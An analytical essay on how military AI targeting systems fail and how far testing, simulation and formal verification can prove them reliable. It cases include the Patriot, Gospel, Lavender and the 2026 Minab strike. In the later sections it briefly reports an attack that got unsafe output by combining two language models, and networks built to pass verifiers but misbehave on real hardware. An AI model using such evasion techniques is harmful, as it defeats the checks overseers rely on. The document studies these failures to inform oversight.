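During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The Patriot classified objects by hand-written rules, so these were not failures of machine learning. The software misclassified friendly aircraft and the missiles worked as intended, whereas in the Patriot failure of 1991 a timing error had kept a battery from firing.

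The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software identified these missiles by their flight profile, using limits wide enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado fell within those limits as it descended towards its base. The battery also sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code, but got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training included little about false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

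In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It noted that 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units created millions of possible encounters. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5 million, so a rule that failed once in a million encounters would misjudge two or three aircraft on average.

The British investigators could criticise the rule's limits because someone had written them down. If a learned classifier had made the same mistake, the investigators would have seen the wrong output but had no written limits to tighten.

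### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has reportedly used at least two AI tools to propose targets in Gaza. One, Gospel, reviews surveillance data and recommends buildings, equipment and people to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the army until 2023, said that Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 war and that the army attacked half of them. Before that, analysts had found about 50 a year.

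The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, reviewed the 2021 war and found that Gospel lacked data on what was not a target, because analysts had thrown away the intelligence they examined and rejected. As with the deleted images of water tankers in the retraining example, a model that learns only from accepted targets can easily give high scores to ordinary buildings that resemble them. The institute's vice-president hoped that the army had since fixed the problem. Nobody has publicly tied this fault in data preparation to a particular wrong strike.

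In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that lists people, to the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian. They said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army approved the list for wide use after checking a sample and finding it 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men did not belong on it. The rate may not have held, because the length of such a list depends on the minimum score for inclusion, and lowering that minimum adds men whom the model rates as less likely to be members.

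The 90 per cent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. If so, this was a systematic labelling error, which is the harmful kind, and the model could have learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of phone calls as a sign of a militant. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted other rescue workers as correct answers, as happened with the mislabelled trucks in the sensor B example.

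The army replied that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. One officer had described spending 20 seconds on each target and being no more than a "stamp of approval". Both statements about how targets were checked could be true if officers skipped a check their orders required. The accounts of the software contradict each other. No outside investigator has publicly examined the model or its training data.

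Many of the deaths would not count as model errors even if every allegation were true. The officers described attacking the homes of low-ranking suspects with unguided bombs that killed everyone inside. The software may have identified such a suspect correctly, and the family would still have died because of how, when and where the army chose to attack.

### Targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that the US military used the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's language model Claude, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, about 340 a day.

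These figures do not show how many targets a learned model found. American analysts had kept lists of Iranian sites for decades, and for many of those sites Maven may only have set a priority or suggested a weapon. Maven is also only partly learned. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a collection of parts, including image models that detect objects, tools for assessing damage, and links to classified databases that people maintain.

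Accounts of what Claude does in the system differ. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate target lists by type and rank them by importance. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps synchronise the other parts and does not recommend targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude scans and summarises documents. An investigator would need to know which account is right, because each function can fail in a different way. For example, a summary can leave out a warning, or a ranking can put a doubtful site near the top.

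### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the legal journal Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate them. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible.

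The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the change from satellite images. The images show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. But the building stayed on the American target list. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that it was listed as a factory.

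An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. According to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the error. Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated".

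The military had another chance to catch the mistake just before the war. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources say senior commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency". Target vetting, an optional step that checks the underlying intelligence, might also have helped, but it is unclear whether anyone began it, according to The Decoder.

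| Possible cause | What it would mean at Minab | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The database still listed the school as a military site | Preliminary inquiry, as several news outlets reported it |
| Human error | Staff did not correct the entry, and commanders disregarded warnings | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
| Model error | A learned model misread an image or document, or ranked the school highly because of a false clue | None published |

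Some accounts blame AI anyway. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, states that Maven's "algorithmic recommendations contributed" to the strike. A machine wrote that text, and the stated reason for listing the incident is that a news article mentioned AI in the campaign. Klare relays a preliminary assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but considers AI's part in the strike unclear. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not been on a target list before Maven was involved.

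Maven could still have passed the mistake along. The Post reports that it suggested targets for the campaign, issued coordinates and set priorities. Even software that did all this perfectly would have sent a missile to the school if the building was listed as a factory.

Defense One argues that the speed of targeting overwhelmed the people who had to verify the data. This is plausible for the last weeks before the attack, when the military added hundreds of sites to the target set. But the entry had been wrong for about a decade, through several earlier reviews, so speed can explain only why the final check failed.

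The full findings might settle some of this. In April, investigators submitted their report to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. On 13 July, 25 senators wrote to demand the complete report within a week (U.S. Senate, 2026). A US official told Cohen that the delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

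### Why a wrong strike is hard to attribute

An investigator could distinguish a model error from bad input by rerunning the system with corrected data. Suppose the software ranked the school 40th out of 1,000 targets when the database listed it as a factory. If the software drops the site once the entry is corrected to "school", it was using its input properly and the database was at fault. If the site stays near the top, the model is relying on something else, perhaps the walls of the base next door, and its training may be at fault.

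This test is possible only if somebody saved the system as it was on 28 February, including its data and the exact version of every model, along with a record of what the operators saw. Any of these can disappear quickly. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and brought in other suppliers, and Kane and Chaudhry report that a January strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release.

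Secrecy limits who could do the test. Cohen's sources say Central Command "locked down" the interviews with service members and let only a handful of officers see them. They also say that by early July, leaders had not ordered the usual in-depth review of satellite images and other intelligence. The US official disputed that this was a lapse, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the review.

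Human approval complicates attribution further. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that people "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. An inquiry can therefore identify who approved a target and record a human error without asking why the software proposed it. The Tornado inquiry did ask, and it cited both the crew's training and the software's criteria. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

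Most strikes are never investigated. If a model mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher, the error is harder to discover than a strike on a school, which leaves names, graves and satellite pictures. The tanker strike leaves a burnt truck on a road, and the attacker may count it as a hit. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

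For these reasons, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that training faults are rare in the field. If such faults had caused ten wrong strikes, and each strike had a 5 per cent chance of an inquiry that found and published the cause, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). If more open inquiries raised the chance of publication to 50 per cent for each strike, the chance of hearing about none would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

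Experiments show that models learn from wrong labels and irrelevant backgrounds, and an Air Force general has described a targeting program that failed a test while its confidence stayed high. But none of this shows that a training fault caused any particular death. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is not a clear example, because it hit a building on the way to its apparent target, which suggests a navigation problem more than a wrong classification.

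### Comparisons with human error

People also make targeting mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 passengers and crew. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warns that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies existing military tasks.

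Albergotti argues that AI would probably have prevented the Minab strike. Software can compare old and new satellite images for changes such as a new wall, and even an internet search could have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also hope for automatic checks against public maps. Such a check seems well worth having, but another alert would have helped only if it reached the right people and they acted on it. An analyst had already spotted the school in 2019, and commanders reportedly disregarded warnings they did receive. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

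According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The data are at least two years old, and image models have improved since. They also measure how often objects were identified correctly, not how often strikes hit the wrong place. A fair judgement of the bad-weather result would require the analysts' score on the same images, since people also see less in fog.

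A model that is worse than people can still help catch their mistakes. Suppose an analyst labels 100 images with 84 per cent accuracy, a model then labels them with 60 per cent accuracy, and their errors are unrelated. The analyst gets 16 wrong, and the model gets about 10 of those right. The model also gets about 34 images wrong that the analyst got right, so somebody has to recheck more than 40 images to correct 10. In practice the benefit would probably be smaller, because camouflage and fog cause both to fail on the same images.

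A fair test would compare analysts who have the tool with analysts who don't, giving both groups the same sites, source material and time. The sites should include schools, clinics and workshops in realistic numbers, and the judges who decide what each site is should not see either group's answers. The results should list missed targets and wrongly chosen ones separately, because a cautious team can avoid choosing wrong targets by proposing very few.

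The number of strikes matters as well as the error rate. If analysts working alone propose 100 targets and 10 are wrong, and with a tool they propose 1,000 and 40 are wrong, the error rate has fallen from 10 to 4 per cent but the number of wrong targets has quadrupled. Albergotti expects automation to be more precise than people, but acknowledges it could produce deadly errors at scale. Whether the larger campaign is worth the extra mistakes depends partly on what the other strikes achieve. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

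## How much can testing prove about a learned weapon?

Testing can show that a learned weapon rarely fails in conditions like those of the tests. Applying that result to a battle requires a separate argument that the conditions match, and this is usually the weakest part of the case for the weapon's reliability. Confirming a very low failure rate would also take too many live trials, because a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials to confirm.

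### Trials without a failure

Suppose a weapon fails in a share *p* of situations. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* need enough trials that a weapon failing at that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

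For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the right-hand side is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so testers need 299 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure | Time at ten live trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 820 years |

The 5 per cent is the chance that a bad weapon passes, which is different from the chance that a passing weapon is bad. If every design sent for testing failed in 1 per cent of situations, about one in twenty would pass, and all of those would be bad.

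To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon fails less than 1 time in 100, testers need 299 trials without a failure, or 473 if it fails once. Learned recognition models seldom get through 299 trials without an error. A model with 95 per cent accuracy has about two chances in ten million of getting 299 images right in a row, so testers usually count its errors and estimate a rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that such an estimate also needs a margin of uncertainty. Three failures in 1,000 trials suggest a rate of 0.003, but a weapon with a true rate of 0.001 would fail three or more times in about 8 per cent of such tests. Thirty failures in 10,000 trials give the same estimate but effectively rule out a true rate of 0.001, since such a weapon would fail that often in less than one in a million tests.

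Engineers already use this method for ordinary safety software, and the international standard IEC 61508 recommends it, according to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022). *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its hard-wired backup protection system had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which takes about 46,000 failure-free tests to confirm with 99 per cent confidence. The main, software-based system had a less strict target of one in 1,000.

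### Conditions of use and independent trials

The formula assumes that testers draw trials from the conditions of use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each kind of case must be as probable in the test as in operation. Suppose a model fails in 0.1 per cent of clear scenes and 20 per cent of smoky ones. If 1 per cent of the test scenes are smoky, its failure rate in the test is 0.3 per cent, and it has a 41 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials. In a battle where half the scenes are smoky, it fails in 10 per cent of scenes.

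Matching test conditions to battle is very hard because testers can't know the mix of smoke, terrain and vehicles in a war that hasn't started, and the enemy can change that mix on purpose. If a tarpaulin thrown over a truck fools the weapon, covered trucks might appear in only one trial in 1,000 on the test range, but an enemy who finds out can cover every truck.

The formula also assumes that the result of one trial does not help predict the next. Ten pictures each of 30 trucks make 300 images, but if the model gets either all or none of a truck's pictures right, the test contains only 30 independent trials. Thirty passes rule out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent, while 300 independent passes would rule out rates above about 1 per cent.

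Salako and Zhao use a simple model of such clustering. It has two numbers: the overall failure rate *x*, and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The chance of *n* passes in a row is:

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

When λ equals *x*, the trials are independent and the expression shrinks to (1 − *x*)^*n*. For a weapon that fails 1 per cent of the time, it gives these results:

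| Probability that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing 299 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent trials) | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 73% |
| 1 | 99% |

In the last row, the weapon either passes every trial or fails every trial, so more trials would add no information. A test held on one range in one week with one set of target vehicles could come close to this.

Salako and Zhao also calculated how confident a cautious assessor should be after a long run of passes. They assumed the assessor allowed a 5 per cent chance that results clustered in this way. Confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero as the passes accumulated. An extremely long run of passes fits a good system, but it also fits tests that are too easy or a checking program that misses failures, as the sensor B labelling script would have done. The calculation takes the most pessimistic view that the assessor's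 doubts allow. It shows a limit on what passes alone can prove, and doesn't mean that passing tests makes a weapon worse.

### One hundred copies of one model

Clustering also matters when many weapons carry the same software. A frozen model gives the same output for the same image on every weapon, so a scene that defeats one copy will defeat the others. Compare 100 weapons that each fail independently 1 per cent of the time with 100 copies that all fail in the same 1 per cent of situations, and assume that all 100 face the same situation:

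| | Independent failures | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |

The copies have no failures at all in most attacks, which can make them look better than the independent weapons until the bad situation occurs. If the failure is mistaking buses for military trucks, all 100 may then attack buses. Real copies fly at different heights and angles, so their camera frames differ and their results fall somewhere between the two columns. The results are closer to the right-hand column when the cause is something all the copies share, such as snow or a new kind of camouflage. Flying 300 copies through the same scene is therefore closer to one trial than to 300.

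*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that systems in a fleet built on one or two underlying models can fail together in ways that tests of a single system can't reveal. It suggests buying from different suppliers. If 50 of the 100 weapons used a second model with unrelated weaknesses, the chance of losing all 100 would fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, while the chance of losing half would be about 2 per cent. But two suppliers may train on the same public images and learn the same shortcut. For example, all eight radar networks that Li and colleagues examined used background clutter. A buyer would have to test both models on the same difficult scenes to find out whether they fail separately.

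### Testing by region, and the comparison with a shell

Testers of ordinary software save effort by grouping inputs that the program treats alike into regions. The ship's gun fires if an object is closing faster than 300 metres per second on a path that passes within 500 metres. Those two limits create four regions. A tester can try one object in each, then a few at the edges, such as 299, 300 and 301 metres per second. A tester can learn a lot from a dozen tests because no line of the program treats 350 metres per second differently from 400.

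A learned network has regions too, but its designers didn't choose them. Wherever the same ReLU units are switched on, the network works as a weighted sum, so a tester could in principle treat each on-off pattern as a region. But 1,000 units have 2^1,000 possible patterns, or about 10^301, and the patterns don't correspond to recognizable situations, such as "truck on sand", that a tester could photograph. Richard and colleagues note that researchers have proposed substitutes, such as counting how many units a set of tests activates, but that these are imperfect and hard to interpret.

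Testers can divide the conditions a weapon may face by factors such as weather, terrain and viewing angle. Ten factors with five settings each give almost 10 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings, which is useful if failures come from one or two factors at a time. But they may miss a failure that occurs only when snow, a low sun and a particular trailer appear together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by staff of the US Defense Department's AI office, accepts that testers can't cover every condition and that a small change in the input may change the output chaotically.

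No weapon gets exhaustive tests, though. Nobody fires an artillery shell at every speed, angle and air temperature, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a learned weapon. But engineers have strong reasons to extend a shell's results to conditions they did not test. Leaving out air resistance, the range of a shell fired at 45 degrees is its speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity:

R = v² / g

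The shell flies 24,475 metres at 490 metres per second and 26,514 metres at 510. An engineer with only those two results could average them to predict 25,494 metres at 500 metres per second, which is 10 metres more than the 25,484 the formula gives. Air resistance complicates the formula and makes the shell's behaviour change faster near the speed of sound, but engineers know this and can fire more test rounds at those speeds.

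A classifier's score also changes smoothly over small enough changes to the image, but those changes may have to be tiny. In the earlier adversarial example, changing each number in a camera frame by about one brightness level out of 255 changed the score by 18. An engineer could safely infer the results between two test images only if the images were almost identical. The number of inputs makes the problem worse. If a shell's flight depends on six quantities, ten values of each give a million combinations, and physics lets engineers skip nearly all of them. Ten values for each of the 921,600 numbers in a camera frame give 10^921,600 combinations. Most of those frames are meaningless noise, but nobody can write down a rule that separates them from the frames a battlefield will produce.

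*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) draws a similar contrast between mechanical systems, which usually fail in predictable, repeatable ways, and AI systems, whose failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. Engineers can test a learned weapon's airframe, motor and fuse as they would test a shell. They have to test its recognition model mainly by sampling, which works well for scenes like those in the sample.

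### Simulation

A simulator can supply the trials that live testing can't. A computer that takes 20 milliseconds per image can run a recognition model on 3 million simulated scenes in about 17 hours. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties where a physical system needs only a few test conditions. Simulation also lets testers try situations that would be dangerous or rare on a range, such as a missile launcher parked among school buses, and change one thing while everything else stays the same.

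However, 3 million passes in a simulator support a claim about the simulator. Let *d* be the share of real situations in which the simulated and the real result would differ. Every real failure is then either a failure in the simulator too or one of those differences, so:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

To measure *d*, testers have to stage the same scenes on a range and in the simulator. If the results match in all 299 of 299 such pairs, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that *d* is below 1 per cent. Even if the simulated failure rate is below one in a million, they can then show only that the real weapon's failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Millions of simulated scenes therefore can't replace the live trials needed to show a very low failure rate.

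Simulation is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Testers can use one simulated failure to decide where to look, then confirm it with a single live trial. Finding no failures is less informative, because the simulator leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of. If the simulated sand lacks the radar texture of real sand, a model that depends on that texture may pass every simulated test and still fail on real sand.

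### Mathematical proofs about networks

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set, including those nobody has tried. The simplest method calculates the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce. The unit in the earlier example outputs max(0, 2*x* − 1) and adds 0.4 times that output to the score, so at *x* = 3 it adds 2. If *x* can be anything between 2.9 and 3.1, calculating the output at those two endpoints is enough to show that it always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, so the unit adds between 1.92 and 2.08.

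In a deep network, these ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. Suppose two units both output *x*, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Better tools also track how values depend on one another. When the result is still inconclusive, they split the problem into two cases, one with a certain unit switched on and one with it off, and each split can double the work.

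An annual competition shows what the best current tools can prove about neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems. The best tool settled 94 per cent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (inputs that break the property). A tool that two people built in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code came second, with 92 per cent. The main track had 24 sets of problems in 2026, up from the 16 reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

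These percentages depend on which sets of problems the competing teams vote into the main track, and most of the networks are small. For images, the usual property is that the network's answer stays the same when every number in the picture changes by up to a set amount. Ladner and colleagues describe networks whose developers trained them specifically to make such proofs possible. Their results on 10,000 test pictures each were:

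| Pictures | Allowed change, in brightness levels out of 255 | Correct | Correct, with a proof | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of the ten-class pictures correctly, so developers gave up much accuracy to get the proofs. A 640 by 480 camera frame contains 300 times as many numbers as one of these pictures. The competition includes an image network with 138 million weights, but only 18 problems used that network, and some of them allowed just one pixel to change.

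The proofs also cover much smaller changes than those that cause trouble in the field. One set of problems involves checking whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or angles such as 0.00025 degrees. In Shaya's radar experiments, the damaging changes of angle were 15 degrees or more. And a proof that an answer is stable doesn't show that it is right. It might be possible to prove that the desert launcher model labels a certain civilian truck on sand a launcher at any brightness.

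Nobody can write "this is a launcher" as a formula about pixels, so verifiers start from a labelled picture and prove something about pictures that differ slightly from it. They can prove much more when each input has a meaning. The competition includes networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, using only five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can check a rule such as "don't advise staying on course when another aircraft is close ahead" over a whole range of distances and speeds. For some control networks with two to six inputs, verifiers try to prove that every state the system can reach within set bounds is safe. A weapon's steering may therefore be easier to verify than its target recognition.

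The verification tools can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Even a correct proof may apply to a network slightly different from the one in the weapon. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers analyse a network with exact arithmetic, while real chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. They built networks that exploited these differences to behave properly in theory but badly on particular hardware, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the bad behaviour. These were deliberate attacks, so they matter most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier.

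### From evidence to an assurance case

Since no single method is enough, developers can combine evidence from several methods in an assurance case, which Kapusta and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. Their main claim for any AI system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this claim into smaller ones that evidence can support.

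For the launcher detector, one such claim might be that it flags fewer than 1 in 100 civilian trucks in the desert by day, seen from 20 to 40 degrees above the horizontal. The evidence might be a test in which it flagged none of 299 civilian trucks. Testers then need an argument that those trucks represent the ones the weapon will meet. For example, they could explain that they used the weapon's own sensor, chose 299 different vehicles at random from the region's roads, and had people who never saw the training labels identify them. Without that argument, the 299 passes don't show how often the detector would flag civilian trucks in use.

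For conventional safety-critical software, much of the argument comes from how engineers wrote and checked the program. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that assurance work builds confidence that the software has no faults at all, and that a low failure rate follows from this:

chance of failure = chance that faults exist × chance of failure if they do

If reviewers are 99 per cent sure that a program has no faults, and a faulty one would fail once in 100 demands, the chance of failure on a given demand is 1 in 10,000. They can reach that figure without running 30,000 tests. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that some prior confidence that a program is fault-free also makes long runs of passes more trustworthy. Neither benefit applies to an image classifier, because its developers already know that it makes mistakes and have to measure its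 failure rate directly. The hand-written code around the classifier can still benefit from both.

### The review by Richard and colleagues

The most detailed recent study of military AI testing, by Richard and colleagues, concerns agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and remember earlier work. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced such a system, Agent Network, to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing". To find out what conclusions testing could support, Richard's team examined 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rely on eight assumptions and concluded that agentic systems weaken all of them.

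They excluded classical machine learning, which includes ordinary target recognition models. The right-hand column below is therefore inferred from how frozen models work.

| Assumption behind the tests | Problem with agentic systems | Frozen target recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes | The system invents its own plans | Weakened: the outputs are a fixed list, but images it treats alike are not |
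| Testers can specify the inputs | The system chooses what to look up | Weakened: the sensor is known, the scenes are not |
| Connections to other systems are fixed | It can gain tools after approval | Holds unless someone changes the equipment |
| Repeated trials come from a stable process | Small differences grow from step to step | Largely holds: same image, same output |
| Evidence stays valid until a declared change | Its memory changes its behaviour | Weakened: the model stays the same but the world changes |
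| The objective is fixed | It may reorder its own priorities | Holds |
| Tests of parts predict the whole | One agent's output is another's input | Partly holds: errors pass to the tracker and the operator |
| A person can supervise | It acts too fast and too obscurely | Weakened by opacity and short decision times |

In one invented scenario, a planning system proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance team between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before it starts. A tester who sorts outputs by type would put both under "transfer a unit" and might check only the first. In another scenario, a ship-tracking system passes its own guesses from one shift to the next along with real observations. Its behaviour changes without a change in version number, so nothing prompts a new test.

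Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim that such a system behaves acceptably. They propose ten narrower claims, which testers could support if the methods mature. Three concern what the system may do: it works within a defined mission, testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks fine, and software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen. Another three concern changes in behaviour: testers can tell a real shift from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and make sure a correction reaches everything that depended on the mistake.

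The last four apply to teams of agents. Testers need to measure how the team's behaviour differs from what tests of its members predicted, observe the messages between agents, trace errors to their origin and detect behaviour that only the team shows. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two language models, each of which had complied less than 3 per cent of the time on its own.

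Richard and colleagues reached these conclusions mainly by reasoning about documents. They did not test any military system, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have filled some of the gaps. Several of their recommendations still suit a target recognition model. Defining the mission limits the conditions that testers have to sample, and giving test evidence an expiry date makes sense when the enemy's vehicles change. Measuring variation matters more between retrained versions of a model than between runs of a frozen one, since D'Amour and colleagues got markedly different behaviour from models that differed only in their random seed.

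### Checks while the weapon is in use

Developers can also add checks that run during a mission. Some try to detect unfamiliar inputs, then refer them to a person or make the weapon hold fire. A common design records the network's internal values for the training images, then measures how far a new image's values are from the nearest of them. There are few public measurements of how well this works on military images. Because the detector relies on the features the model has learned, it can miss an unfamiliar object when the model has learned a shortcut. In the desert launcher example, a civilian truck on sand has the same two feature values, sand and no tube, as the 200 training images of launchers under netting, so the detector would find 200 exact matches and report nothing unusual.

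Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It raises 67 alarms, of which 18 are right and 49 are wrong, and it misses two unfamiliar images. That may be acceptable if an analyst has time to check 67 images. Simple measurements outside the network, such as Shaya's suggestion of comparing the sensor's angle with the training angles, avoid the shared weakness because they don't need learned features.

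Limits in separate hand-written code are easier to trust because engineers can read the code and test it region by region. Such code can stop an attack outside a marked area, after a set time or beyond a maximum number of strikes, whatever score the model gives. These limits reduce harm by reducing how many civilian objects the weapon meets. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 1 per cent of the civilian trucks it meets, and 1,000 trucks are spread evenly over 100 square kilometres. If it searches the whole area, it attacks about ten of them. If it is confined to 4 square kilometres, it meets about 40 trucks and attacks 0.4 on average, even though the model is no better.

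The code can enforce a rule only if it can measure what the rule depends on. A rule against leaving an area requires a reliable position, which jamming can corrupt. A rule against attacking civilians requires recognising them, usually with the same learned model. For agentic systems, Richard and colleagues describe programs that check each proposed action against written rules and block violations before they take effect. Researchers have tested these programs in only a narrow range of operating conditions.

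Once the weapon is in the field, developers can monitor it for drift, a gradual decline in performance. Colijn and Podar mention new uniforms as one possible cause. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to repeat their checks periodically or after particular events, and make the original assurance depend on these repeat checks. Monitoring the inputs is relatively easy, since software can detect that images have become darker or that a new vehicle shape is common. But detecting a change in the inputs doesn't show how many errors it causes.

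Analysts can measure a model's error rate only by confirming what its targets were, and such confirmation is scarce in war. Suppose they can establish the truth for 50 flagged targets a month, 2 per cent of flags are usually wrong, and they investigate whenever they find three or more errors in a month. If the error rate triples to 6 per cent, they will have only a 58 per cent chance of noticing in any given month. They will also investigate in about 8 per cent of normal months. Checking more flags would help, but this method detects errors only after they happen and never counts targets that the model failed to flag.

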